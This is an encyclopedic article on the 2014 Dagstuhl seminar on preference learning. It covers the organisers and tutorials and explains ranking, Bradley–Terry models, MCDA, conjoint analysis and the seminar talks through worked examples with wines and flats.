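# Dagstuhl Seminar 14101 on Preference Learning (March 2014)

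## The seminar and its subject

Dagstuhl Seminar 14101, "Preference Learning", was a research meeting held from 2 to 7 March 2014 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Preference learning is the part of machine learning that predicts how alternatives will be ranked from examples of which ones somebody preferred to others. A search engine does this when it reorders results according to the links people click, as does a shop when it predicts from past purchases what a customer would like next. Economics, market research, operations research and the study of voting had their own preference models, some much older than those in machine learning, and the seminar brought together researchers from all these fields.

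### The week at Dagstuhl

A Dagstuhl seminar is an invitation-only meeting, usually a week long, for about 25 or 40 researchers. According to *Dagstuhl Seminars*, Schloss Dagstuhl's description of the format, the meetings are more for exchanging and developing ideas than for presenting finished results. A published report follows each seminar. The report for this one, *Preference Learning* (2014) by Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, is 27 pages long and consists mostly of abstracts.

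The seminar report names five editors, who were also the organisers: Johannes Fürnkranz (then at TU Darmstadt), Eyke Hüllermeier (University of Marburg), Cynthia Rudin (MIT), Scott Sanner (NICTA, a research institute in Canberra) and Roman Słowiński (Poznań University of Technology). Słowiński came from multiple criteria decision aiding (MCDA), the branch of operations research that helps a decision maker choose among, rank or sort alternatives on several conflicting criteria. The participant list and Schloss Dagstuhl's web page for the event, *Preference Learning*, have the same 44 names. Rudin's is not among them, so she appears not to have attended. Most participants gave European addresses, 25 of them in Germany or France, and only one, K. Brent Venable of Tulane University, gave an American one.

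Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, who wrote the summary, said they wanted to advance the state of the art, consolidate a field "still in an early stage of its development" and connect it with neighbouring fields. All of Monday went to tutorials in which each community explained its basics to the others. The tutorials covered machine learning, recommender systems, MCDA, market research, and artificial intelligence and social choice (the theory of voting and collective decisions). The programme lists five titles, but the organisers counted six tutorials because the last one had two parts.

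Ten sessions of contributed talks filled most of the remaining days, with a hike and a wine tasting in Trier on Wednesday afternoon. The report has 28 abstracts of these talks. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminar 14101*, the preliminary programme, also lists 28 talks, though not quite the same ones, and gives most speakers 15 or 30 minutes. The schedule was fuller than the centre's description of its seminars suggests, but the organisers gave priority to discussion when a session ran over time. Two further sessions, on Tuesday and Thursday afternoon, were for discussion only. They produced a table comparing three of the disciplines and a plan for a joint special issue of the *European Journal of Operational Research*, in which each community would try its own tools on the same industrial dataset.

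### The events before it

Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz had been working towards such a meeting for years. In September 2008 they ran a workshop on preference learning in Antwerp, at ECML/PKDD, the main European conference on machine learning and data mining. It began a regular series, with a second workshop, also run by them, in Bled in 2009 and a third in Barcelona in 2010. There had been earlier events on the subject. *Preference Learning* (2012), the slides of a later tutorial by Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz, lists a workshop with "Preference Learning" in its title at a German AI conference in 2003, and related events going back to 2001. However, ECML/PKDD's announcement for Bled, *Preference Learning (PL-09)*, describes Antwerp as the first workshop on the subject.

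The series led to a book, *Preference Learning*, edited by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier. Springer published it in October 2010 with a 2011 copyright date, which is presumably why citations disagree about the year. The editors presented it as the first volume devoted to the topic, and conceded that the new field had neither a definition nor an agreed list of topics. They tried to organize the field by sorting its problems into types and giving them a common notation. Eleven of the 44 people at the Dagstuhl seminar, including the two editors, had written for the book.

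The journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on preference learning in 2013, with seven papers chosen from twelve submissions. Rudin co-authored one of them and Słowiński another, which introduced an MCDA method to machine learning readers. In the editorial, *Preference learning and ranking*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz (2013) wrote that the topic "has established itself as a new subfield of machine learning" and announced the Dagstuhl seminar for the following March. After the seminar they called the field early-stage, which seems slightly inconsistent. But their evidence for "established" was a growing number of papers and workshops, and a field can have many of both before its members agree on what they are doing.

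### Ranking objects and ranking labels

The two main problems in the machine learning researchers' tutorial were object ranking and label ranking. Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain both using wine as an example in their survey *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024).

In object ranking, the objects to rank change from one task to the next, while the context stays fixed. Each object is represented by a list of features, such as a red wine's acidity, chlorides, density and sulphates. The algorithm receives comparisons between some wines ("this one tastes better than that one") and must learn a rule that can sort any other set of red wines by quality. The rule can rank wines that nobody has compared because they have the same kinds of features.

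In label ranking, the alternatives stay the same while the context changes. Hüllermeier and Słowiński's example is a list of four wines: Biferno Rosso, Signature Malbec, Karia Chardonnay and Sauvignon Blanc. The model uses only the wines' names, along with features of the occasion, such as the time of day or the type of meal. The algorithm ranks the four wines for each occasion. It might put the Malbec first for steak and the Sauvignon Blanc first for oysters. A label ranker of this kind cannot rank a fifth wine. A plain object ranker gives the same order at lunch as at dinner.

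(The 2010 book has a third type, instance ranking, in which the training examples carry ratings, such as one to five stars, instead of comparisons.)

Either way the output is a whole ranking, so scoring it needs a finer measure than "right or wrong". Two measures are common. The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order. The Spearman distance is the sum of the squared differences between each item's predicted and true positions. Suppose the true order of four items is B, A, C, D and the prediction is B, D, C, A. Three of the six pairs are in the wrong order (A with C, A with D, C with D), so the Kendall distance is 3. A and D are each two places off, so the Spearman distance is 4 + 4 = 8. The choice of measure can change which ranking an algorithm should output, as an example below shows.

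### Two routes to a ranking

One way to get a ranking is to learn a utility function, which gives each alternative a number, and then sort by the number. The training data need not contain any numbers. If someone preferred wine a to wine b, the unknown function u should make u(a) greater than u(b). The algorithm looks for a function that satisfies as many of these constraints as it can. When u is a weighted sum of the features, u(a) > u(b) holds exactly when the weighted sum of the differences between the two wines' features is positive, so any method that learns to separate positive from negative examples can be used. Hüllermeier and Słowiński trace the general idea to Gerald Tesauro, who in 1989 used two copies of one neural network to score two states and trained them on which state was better. After training, a single copy can score a state. For label ranking, where no features of the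 alternatives are available, each label gets its own utility function of the context.

The other way is to learn the relation "a is preferred to b" directly. The model takes two alternatives and predicts which one is preferred, or the probability that one is preferred to the other. In label ranking, this can mean training a separate model for every pair of labels, which requires six models for the four wines and 45 for a list of ten.

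The two routes differ in what they can express. A utility function forces preferences to be transitive, meaning that whoever prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. This holds for any data and any learning algorithm, because if u(a) > u(b) and u(b) > u(c), then u(a) > u(c). A utility function also makes every two alternatives comparable, because any two numbers can be compared.

A model that compares pairs does not guarantee transitive preferences. Its outputs for (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c) are separate, so it can put a over b, b over c and c over a. It can also reverse its preference within a single pair when the order of the inputs changes. Hüllermeier and Słowiński give a simple fix for this second problem, which is to run the model in both orders and use the difference between the outputs, but they have no such fix for the lack of transitivity.

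Whether this freedom is a defect depends on what the model is for. Psychologists have known since at least the 1960s that people and animals show intransitive preferences, and a model that cannot represent a cycle will misdescribe them. At the 2009 Bled workshop, Tapio Pahikkala, who later came to Dagstuhl, and his co-authors presented work on learning relations like rock-paper-scissors, where no option is best. But if the user wants a ranked list, a further step has to turn the pairwise comparisons into one.

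The simplest method is to add up each alternative's results, which gives its Borda score. Hüllermeier (2014) worked through a case with four alternatives in *An Introduction to Preference Learning*, a lecture given in Paris five weeks before the seminar. Each entry below is the predicted degree to which the row's alternative is preferable to the column's.

| | B | A | D | C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
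| B | – | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| A | 0.3 | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 |

The scores give the order B, A, D, C. A ranks above D because it does slightly better against the other two, although D beats A by 0.6 to 0.4 in the direct comparison. If the entries are correct probabilities, the Borda order is the best possible one by the Spearman distance. By the Kendall distance, the order B, D, A, C is better because it agrees with the more likely preference in every pair. It puts an average of 1.6 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.8 for the Borda order. The same pairwise predictions can therefore support two different rankings even when they contain no cycle. If they do contain a cycle, no ranking agrees with every pair.

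### The Bradley–Terry model

Real judgements are noisy. The same taster may prefer wine a on Monday and wine b on Tuesday, and a strict rule that the higher utility always wins would have to treat one of the two days as a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model makes the outcome a matter of probability:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Suppose u(a) = 2 and u(b) = 1. The probability that a is preferred to b is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the utilities matters, so utilities of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, equal utilities give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the model means choosing the utilities that make the observed judgements most probable. If a won 73 of 100 comparisons with b, the estimated difference is about 1.

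*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo described the model in 1928 and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. The Plackett–Luce model is a version for whole rankings. It picks the first item with probability proportional to exp(u), then the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. With two items, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

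Bradley–Terry rests on a utility function, so it is transitive, but only at the level of probabilities. If a third wine c has utility 0, then a is more likely than not to beat b, b to beat c, and a to beat c. Individual judgements can still form a cycle. With these utilities and one independent comparison per pair, this happens about 13% of the time, so a few cycles in a dataset are not evidence against the model. The model fails when a *usually* beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a, because no choice of utilities can produce that pattern.

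Such patterns can arise even if every judge is consistent. Take three judges with the orders a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled judgements would give all three alternatives the same utility, as if no judge had a preference. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) similarly found that no single ordering plus noise could account for the inconsistencies in language models' choices between items, and that a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models predicted the choices better.

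## How three disciplines learn a preference

The table from the discussion sessions compares preference learning (PL), MCDA and conjoint analysis. Conjoint analysis is a market-research method that estimates how much each attribute of a product matters to people from their choices among designed alternatives. The table has no column for recommender systems or social choice. The full version, in the report by Fürnkranz and colleagues, has 14 rows. These six, slightly shortened, hold most of the differences:

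| | PL | MCDA | Conjoint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem focus | predictions | user or decision maker | model |
| User interaction | typically none, but possible in active learning | constructive, with the user in the loop | before data collection |
| Nature of the data | noisy | consistent, possibly after correction | noisy but well designed |
| Model assumptions | possibly weak, with massive data to compensate | stronger, with an axiomatic foundation | interpretable, often linear models |
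| Success criteria | accuracy metrics, internal validation | user satisfaction (difficult to measure) | external, business-oriented evaluation |
| Application domains | broad but "typically not safety-critical", automated decisions | broad, possibly safety-critical, one-shot decisions | business and marketing |

### One buyer and six flats

Suppose that someone wants to buy a flat, and that every flat has a score between 0 and 1 for its location and another for its size. The value of a flat to this buyer is w × location + (1 − w) × size, where w is the weight of location. (MCDA usually works with a more general additive formula, in which each score first goes through a curve of its own.) There are six flats:

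| Flat | Location | Size | Value if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

The buyer prefers flat A to flat B. A scores 0.5 higher on location and 0.4 lower on size, so 0.5w must be greater than 0.4(1 − w), which means w is above 4/9, or about 0.44. By the same arithmetic, C is better than D if w is above 1/3, and E is better than F if w is above 5/8. Which of C and D would the buyer prefer, and which of E and F?

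### Predicting what people will choose

Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz's tutorial abstract, in the report by Fürnkranz and colleagues, emphasises generalisation to unseen data and the choice of a loss function, both typical of machine learning. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the truth, as the Kendall distance does for rankings. Researchers use the loss to score a finished model, and the learning algorithm can minimise it during training.

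PL data usually come from many people, often without anyone asking them questions. Hüllermeier and Słowiński cite work from 2002 by Thorsten Joachims, who inferred preferences from clicks on search results. If a user clicks on one link and skips its neighbours, the algorithm ranks the clicked page above the skipped ones for that user. A single click is weak evidence because people sometimes click by mistake, but over millions of clicks these mistakes largely cancel out.

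Preference learning researchers do not expect a good model to fit the data perfectly, because the data are noisy. A model that did would have learned the mistakes too, and would probably predict new choices worse. Researchers therefore train the model on one part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest.

This defines success clearly and allows the model to take almost any form. With enough data, a deep neural network can find patterns that nobody would have thought to write into a formula. Its users may never understand why it ranks one item above another, but they can check how often it is right.

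For the flats, a property website could fit w to the choices of thousands of earlier visitors. If the result is 0.6, the model predicts that the buyer will prefer C to D and, by a small margin (0.54 to 0.52), F to E. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these two values without rescaling, gives F a probability of only 0.505. The buyer's own answer about A and B is one data point among thousands and hardly changes w. A better model could let w depend on features of the visitor, such as age or family size, but researchers would still judge it mainly by its average accuracy over all visitors.

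This is reasonable for a website, because a visitor who sees two flats in the wrong order loses a few seconds. It also fits the table's entry that PL applications are "typically not safety-critical", which gives e-commerce as its example. The entry describes where people were using PL in 2014, but the definition of PL doesn't restrict it to low-stakes uses. Hüllermeier and Słowiński kept the wording in their own table ten years later, explaining that PL is less common in safety-critical areas unless a human expert can check and correct its output. However, their list of applications also includes personalised medicine, so there are exceptions.

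### Advising one decision maker

Słowiński's tutorial started with dominance, which an adviser can determine before asking anyone anything. One alternative dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. According to the abstract in the report by Fürnkranz and colleagues, this is the only objective information in the problem, and it leaves many pairs undecided. Flat A dominates C, D and E, but dominance does not rank A against B, C against D or E against F. To compare those pairs, the adviser needs this buyer's values, and data on other buyers cannot replace them because the advice is for this buyer.

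The adviser could ask the buyer to state w directly, but few people know how much extra size would make up for a worse location. Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that a 1967 survey already listed 24 methods of estimating additive utilities, which they take as proof of how hard direct questions are. The tutorial therefore concentrated on examples of decisions, which people find easier to make than to explain. The buyer might say that A is better than B, that a certain flat belongs in the class "good", or that another should be among the top 5%.

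The adviser then builds a model that agrees with these examples. The model may be a value function, like the formula for the flats, a set of "if …, then …" rules, or an outranking relation. In an outranking relation, a is at least as good as b if criteria with enough of the total weight support this and no criterion opposes it strongly enough to veto it. Unlike a value function, an outranking relation can leave two alternatives incomparable.

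Many value functions usually agree with the same examples. UTA, an MCDA method from 1982, picks one of them by linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints), although the others may rank the remaining alternatives differently. In *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning*, Słowiński (2023) ranks countries by the quality of their digital infrastructure using two value functions that reproduce the same stated comparisons, and the two rankings differ substantially.

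Robust ordinal regression, which Salvatore Greco and co-workers introduced in 2008, avoids this arbitrary choice by keeping every compatible value function. It produces two relations:

- a is *necessarily* preferred to b if every compatible value function gives a at least as high a value as b.
- a is *possibly* preferred to b if at least one compatible value function does.

To find out whether C is necessarily preferred to D, the software searches for a compatible value function that ranks D higher. D ranks higher only if w is below 1/3, but the buyer's answer about A and B requires w to be above 4/9, so no such function exists and C is necessarily preferred. E and F are each possibly preferred to the other, because F ranks higher if w is between 4/9 and 5/8 and E ranks higher if w is above 5/8. The adviser therefore makes no recommendation between E and F and asks another question.

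The single answer about A and B also determines which flat ranks first. A beats F whenever w is above 3/7, which is slightly less than 4/9, so A is the best of the six flats for every compatible weight. E can rank anywhere from second to fifth. MCDA researchers use such ranges to decide what to ask next. In Słowiński's ranking of countries, Bulgaria had a narrow range and the UK a wide one, and one suggested new comparison was between the UK and Ireland. For the flats, the obvious question is whether the buyer prefers E or F. If the buyer prefers E, w must be above 5/8, which puts E in second place. The questions end when the buyer finds the recommendation convincing.

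Suppose the buyer now adds that D is better than C. This requires a w below 1/3, which contradicts the earlier answer. A PL algorithm would normally treat the contradiction as noise. An MCDA adviser shows the buyer which statements conflict. Hüllermeier and Słowiński list three ways to proceed: revise a statement, accept a model that fits only approximately, or use a more complex model.

The third may well be the right one here. A buyer who needs a size of at least 0.3 and has no use for more space would prefer A to B and also D to C. The simple formula cannot represent this, but the general additive one can, because its curve for size can rise steeply up to 0.3 and then stay flat. Under the general formula, preferring A to B does not imply preferring C to D. The simple formula produces that implication partly because it gives each extra unit of size the same value. MCDA researchers care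 about the axioms behind a model because such assumptions can affect its conclusions.

The strength of the approach is that the adviser can justify the advice to the person who has to live with it. Given the formula, C beats D for every weight that agrees with what the buyer said. A method that is right on average offers little reassurance to someone who buys a flat once, or to people facing the other one-shot and safety-critical decisions in the table's MCDA column. The weakness is the success criterion in the table, user satisfaction, which is difficult to measure and can be high even when the advice is bad.

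If too many pairs remain undecided, the analyst can sample compatible value functions at random and count how often each alternative wins. When all weights between 4/9 and 1 are equally likely, E beats F in 67.5% of cases, so the adviser would lean towards E, while the website predicted F. The website's prediction is based on what other people chose, whereas the adviser's figure is based on one answer from the buyer and the assumption that the weights are equally likely, which is a convention and not based on data.

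### Measuring a market

In the third tutorial, Daniel Baier of BTU Cottbus presented conjoint analysis as the most widely applied method for measuring consumer preferences in business. His abstract, in the report by Fürnkranz and colleagues, refers to an overview of 1,899 commercial applications and divides the method into five steps. Eggers, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, work through a similar procedure for a company that wants to sell an e-book reader:

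1. *Choose the attributes and their levels.* The company varies storage (4, 8 or 16 GB), screen size (5, 6 or 7 inches), colour (black, white or silver) and price (€79, €99, €119 or €139). Researchers can find out which attributes matter from focus groups or interviews, which is presumably what the table means by interaction "prior to data collection".
2. *Design hypothetical products.* The levels allow 108 combinations, too many to show to everyone. The researchers select some of them and group them into sets. In a good design each level appears equally often and the attributes are uncorrelated. In a shop, readers with more storage usually cost more, which makes it hard to separate the effect of storage from that of price. In the experiment, a 16 GB reader can cost €79.
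3. *Collect responses.* Each respondent sees ten sets of three readers and picks one reader from each set, or none.
4. *Estimate the model.* The utility of a reader is the sum of the utilities of its levels. The probability of choosing it follows the multinomial logit model, which is the Bradley–Terry model when there are only two options. With simulated data for 200 respondents, the utility of storage rises from −0.39 for 4 GB to 0.44 for 16 GB, and that of price falls from 0.84 at €79 to −0.84 at €139.
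5. *Predict choices.* If the only reader on the market is black and has 4 GB, a 6-inch screen and a price of €139, the model predicts that 43.7% of people would buy it and the rest would buy none. With 8 GB the figure is 52.1%.

The company wants the model itself, because managers can use it to answer their questions. They can compare the gain from extra storage with the cost of making it. They can also see that customers would pay about €17 more for a white reader than for a silver one.

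The weakness of conjoint analysis is that respondents answer survey questions and usually spend no money. Researchers often test the model on choice sets they held back, but this only measures how well it predicts other survey answers. To give respondents a real incentive, some studies make them buy a product they chose, at the price shown, from a budget the researchers provide. Eggers and colleagues report that this substantially improves predictions, but warn that the predicted percentages come close to market shares only if the experiment covers everything that affects buyers, including all the competitors. This helps explain why the table lists external evaluation as the test for conjoint analysis. A company finds out how good the model was when the product goes on sale.

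A developer deciding which flats to build could run such a study with the six flats. The three pairs in the example would make a small but usable design. Each pair has a different threshold for w (1/3, 4/9 and 5/8), so a customer who answered all three questions without error would fall into one of four ranges. Real answers contain errors, and a real study would need more questions. In the 42 marketing studies that Eggers and colleagues counted, the most common range was 11 to 15 choice sets. With many more, respondents get tired and make more mistakes, or start to look mainly at the price.

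The developer would want to know the spread of w across customers as well as its average. Suppose w is 0.4 for a third of them and 0.7 for the other two thirds. The average is 0.6, the same as on the website, and a customer with this weight would prefer F to E. But two thirds of the customers prefer E, so a developer who built for the average customer would build the less popular flat. The e-book model has the same limitation because it estimates one set of utilities for all respondents. Eggers and colleagues suggest that differences between consumers are a likely reason for its rather poor fit, and more advanced estimation methods account for these differences.

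Knowing the spread would also help predict the original buyer's choice. In this market, anyone who prefers A to B must have a w of 0.7, since 0.4 is below 4/9, and would therefore choose E over F. The buyer's one answer was not enough to determine that choice, and the average weight predicted it wrongly.

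## Where the disciplines disagree, and what the talks showed

### Found or constructed preferences

The example of the flats assumed that the buyer has a weight w and the adviser only has to find it. Salvatore Greco, one of the inventors of robust ordinal regression, disputed this at the seminar. According to the abstract in the report by Fürnkranz and colleagues, the model and the decision maker learn from each other, and the method does not uncover a preference model already in the decision maker's mind. On this view, a buyer who has never weighed location against size has no w until the adviser's questions force a choice.

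Andreas Geyer-Schulz analysed a decision maker who has no preferences and picks every option with equal probability. If an observer does not know how many options there are, these random choices can look like preferences that reverse. A simple example (not from the talk) is a shopper who picks at random among all possible non-empty baskets. If the shop has two products, there are two baskets with one product and one with both, so the shopper buys a single product twice as often as a pair. With four products, there are four single-product baskets and six pairs, so the shopper buys pairs more often. An observer who did not notice the larger range might conclude that the shopper's taste had changed.

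Geyer-Schulz found reversals only when the number of options was small, and linked them to the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the principle that adding an option should not change the order of the others. The result is a reason for caution when inferring preferences from behaviour, but it is not evidence that real shoppers have no preferences.

In *Preference elicitation for MCDA*, Mousseau takes the middle position that a decision maker's convictions come partly from existing values and past experience, and partly from the questioning itself. This seems plausible for most people, but it leaves open how large each part is.

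Hüllermeier and Słowiński later made a related argument. A weather forecast can be compared with the actual weather, which does not depend on the forecast, and a disease exists whether or not a doctor diagnoses it. But if a model's output is a decision, such as which therapy to give, there may be no true answer to compare it with. At best, the doctor gets some indication of how well the chosen therapy worked. The training data also contain the biases of the people who made the earlier decisions, and a model can score well by copying those biases.

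This does not show that preferences are constructed, because a buyer can firmly prefer one flat to another even if there is no fact about which one the buyer *should* choose.

Researchers could test Greco's claim more directly by asking two groups of buyers the same questions in different orders and then having everyone rank the same flats. If the preferences existed beforehand, the order should make no systematic difference to the rankings. Hüllermeier and Słowiński say that a decision maker's progress in learning is "non-measurable", which seems too strong. Researchers can measure whether answers change, though they may not be able to tell whether the new ones are better.

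### Can a learner optimise the measure that judges it?

The Tuesday afternoon programme had two consecutive talks that seem to contradict each other. Both concerned the gap between the measure researchers use to judge a ranking and the objective an algorithm minimises during training.

Ranking measures are hard to optimise directly because they change in jumps. Raising a page's score slightly has no effect on the measure until the page overtakes another, so the measure doesn't show whether a small change is a step in the right direction. Most algorithms therefore minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Researchers prefer convex surrogates, which are bowl-shaped and have no local dips where an algorithm could get stuck. For classification, a well-chosen convex surrogate leads to the best possible classifier given enough data.

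Nicolas Usunier showed that this guarantee does not extend to ranking. For some of the most common measures of search engine quality, no convex objective can produce an optimal ranking function, even with unlimited data. Wojciech Kotłowski showed that for one measure, the rank loss, very simple convex objectives are enough.

An example shows how both can be right. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car, for which pages A and B are relevant, and the other 40% want the animal, for which only page C is relevant. The rank loss counts the pairs in which an irrelevant page is above a relevant one. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the first relevant page is at the top, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third.

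| Order | Average rank loss (lower is better) | Average reciprocal rank (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| A, C, B | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| C, A, B | 1.2 | 0.70 |

By the rank loss, the best order is A, B, C. By reciprocal rank it is A, C, B, because people who want the car have already found a good page in first place and gain nothing from another in second. (Swapping A and B changes none of these numbers.)

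If a convex objective treats all pages alike and is lowest when A, C and B have the scores 3, 2 and 1, it must be equally low when A and B trade scores, because A and B are relevant to exactly the same people. A convex function that is lowest at two points is also lowest halfway between them, where all three pages have a score of 2. Whatever the original scores were, A and B tie at the halfway point, so C cannot be between them. The objective therefore cannot reliably lead to the order that is best by reciprocal rank. The tie is harmless for the rank loss, because its best order has A and B next to each other.

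The rank loss is easy to optimise for another reason. Putting A above C is a mistake if C is relevant and A is not, and the opposite order is a mistake if A is relevant and C is not. The probability of the second case minus that of the first equals the probability that A is relevant minus the probability that C is. An algorithm can therefore score each page separately by its probability of being relevant and then sort. Kotłowski's "pointwise" losses work this way, with weights for versions of the rank loss in which some mistakes count more than others. With 1,000 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant examples, the algorithm only has to process 2,000 examples instead of a million pairs. Antti Airola's talk described another way to reduce the computation, which keeps the pairwise objective but uses data structures that avoid listing every pair.

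Krzysztof Dembczyński had already described both sides in 2012, at a workshop that Pirlot and Mousseau organised in Mons. He said that simple surrogates lead to the optimal solution for pairwise disagreement, but that the answer for ranking measures in general was "rather negative".

The mathematics is not in dispute, but Usunier's result does not establish how much worse a convex objective performs in practice. In the example, it is the difference between 0.73 and 0.80. Researchers could test this on real searches by comparing convex and non-convex methods, but they would still have to decide which measure best reflects what users want.

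### How many questions to ask

Four of the talks were about learning preferences from limited feedback, but they had different ideas of when a learner knows enough.

Nir Ailon's learner shows a ranked list of n items to one user after another, without asking them any questions. The loss for each user is the position, counting from zero, of the item they were looking for. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the loss of the best single ranking, chosen with hindsight. If 60 users want item A, 30 want B and 10 want C, the best single ranking is A, B, C, with a loss of 30 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 50. A learner with a total loss of 70 therefore has a regret of 20.

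Ailon and two co-authors found an algorithm whose expected regret is at most a constant times n√OPT + n², where OPT is the total loss of the best ranking. If 100 times as many users arrive with the same mix of wishes, OPT grows 100-fold but its square root only tenfold, so the regret per user shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses what the users want, so their preferences need not be stable. In a harder version, where the learner sees only the loss and not which item the user wanted, the regret after T rounds is at most of the order of n^1.5 × √T.

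Róbert Busa-Fekete presented a method for finding the most probable ranking, or the item most likely to be in first place, by having people compare two items at a time. The method is meant to use as few comparisons as possible to reach a chosen level of confidence. Busa-Fekete assumed that people's rankings follow a Mallows model, in which rankings become less likely the further they are from one central ranking. With the Kendall distance, each additional pair ordered differently from the central ranking multiplies the probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1.

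If φ is 0.5, two neighbouring items in the central ranking appear in that order in two thirds of comparisons, so about 50 comparisons are enough for the majority to be right 99% of the time. If φ is 0.9, people differ much more, and reaching the same confidence takes about 2,000 comparisons.

The assumption also guarantees that some item beats every other item. Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that such an item need not exist in general. The three judges in the first section have none because their majority preferences form a cycle, and a Mallows model cannot describe them.

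Paolo Viappiani's talk concerned a single decision maker and a complicated model, the Choquet integral. This model gives a weight to every group of criteria, so it can represent a buyer for whom a good location and a large size are worth more together than separately. Five criteria require 30 weights and ten require 1,022, too many to ask about one by one. The questions therefore stop when the learner can make a good decision, even if most of the weights are still uncertain.

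Its rule is called minimax regret, where regret is the most the decision maker could lose by following the recommendation. Among the six flats, A is already the best for every compatible weight, so its regret is zero and no more questions are needed.

If only E and F were left, recommending F could leave the buyer up to 0.3 worse off (if w is 1), and recommending E at most about 0.14 (if w is close to 4/9). The rule is to recommend E and ask another question only if a loss of 0.14 would be too much. At the Mons workshop, Viappiani had presented a result that under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask the user to choose from, which makes such questions more useful.

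Scott Sanner's approach replaces the worst case with probabilities. It starts with all weights equally likely, and each answer rules out some of them. The remaining weights form a region with flat sides, and Sanner showed how to calculate probabilities over this region exactly, without random sampling. In the earlier example of the flats, the region is an interval, and an exact calculation gives the same 67.5% for E over F as sampling did. Real problems have more weights, so the calculation needs volumes instead of lengths. The method assumes an additive utility function. It also seems to assume that people answer without error, because a mistaken answer would permanently rule out the true weights.

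(Ad Feelders gave an example of how one answer can replace many questions. If a bank's expert rejects a loan applicant, the bank can infer that it should also reject everyone who scores worse on all criteria. Feelders looked for the questions that allow the most inferences of this kind.)

The number of questions therefore depends on what the learner has to guarantee and how consistent people are. A useful test would try several methods on the same real users and count the questions each method needs to reach a recommendation that the users still accept some weeks later.

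### Whose preferences count

In his second talk, Daniel Baier treated the question of how to combine data from many people as a prediction problem. Market researchers used to divide consumers into segments, called latent classes, inferred from their choices. Newer Bayesian methods estimate separate utilities for each consumer, using data from the whole population to supplement that person's few answers. Baier found that Bayesian models with segments were clearly better than those without at predicting choices among competing products.

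The developer's customers in the last section, whose w was either 0.4 or 0.7, suggest why. If a customer had answered few questions, a model without segments would pull its estimate of their w towards the average of 0.6, which is nobody's weight, whereas a model with segments would pull it towards 0.4 or 0.7.

Francesca Rossi spoke about opinions expressed in text. Sentiment analysis software classifies a comment as positive, negative or neutral, which works well for one product but can mislead when people compare several. Suppose six people like both phone X and phone Y but prefer Y, while four like X and dislike Y. All ten are positive about X and only six about Y, so X seems more popular, even though six of the ten would choose Y. Rossi and co-authors proposed a form of the Borda count that uses both sentiment and preferences between items, and examined how it behaves when most people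 have said nothing about most items.

Both of these methods give everyone an equal say, whereas Toby Walsh's PeerRank, a method for students who grade each other, gives more weight to grades awarded by students who have good grades themselves. Since everyone's grade depends on everyone else's, PeerRank solves for a self-consistent set of grades, much as Google's PageRank does for web pages.

Suppose that P and Q give each other 0.9, that both give R 0.3, and that R gives both of them 0.3. The plain average for P and Q is 0.6. If each grade counts in proportion to the grader's own grade, P and Q end up with 0.72, because R's low grade makes R's opinion count for less. (PeerRank also rewards students for grading accurately, which this example leaves out.)

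That is an improvement if R is a poor judge, but it makes matters worse if P and Q are friends who inflated each other's grades. Walsh tested PeerRank on synthetic data, which can't show how often good students are also good graders. A teacher could check this by marking the same work independently.

Ulrich Junker raised the problem that a group may not choose what its members' preferences suggest. In his approach, a model uses the members' preferences to make a default prediction of the group's choice. If the group chooses something else, the model learns a new group preference that overrides the default.

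Researchers can use data to test whether segments improve prediction or whether PeerRank's grades match a teacher's, but not to settle whether everyone should have an equal say. Even using a standard measure of accuracy involves a value judgment. Hüllermeier and Słowiński warn that a model with the best average performance may perform worse for an ethnic minority because that benefits a larger group.

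### What became of the exchange

The planned special issue of the *European Journal of Operational Research*, for which the communities were to work on one industrial dataset, does not seem to have appeared. Greco and Kadziński (2018) did edit a group of papers on a similar subject for the journal, titled *Feature cluster: Learning perspectives in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis*. Greco had been at Dagstuhl, but it is unclear whether the papers were connected to the original plan. Mousseau and Pirlot, who also attended, edited a collection on preference learning for another journal, but its deadlines were in autumn 2013, so that project began before the seminar.

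A shared dataset would have met a need. At a workshop later in 2014 (DA2PL 2014), Jairo Cugliari and two co-authors complained that MCDA methods were hard to compare because so few datasets existed, and that a typical problem had at most 20 or 30 alternatives. They proposed simulating new data from the existing sets. Another paper at the workshop reported a lack of benchmark data for label ranking.

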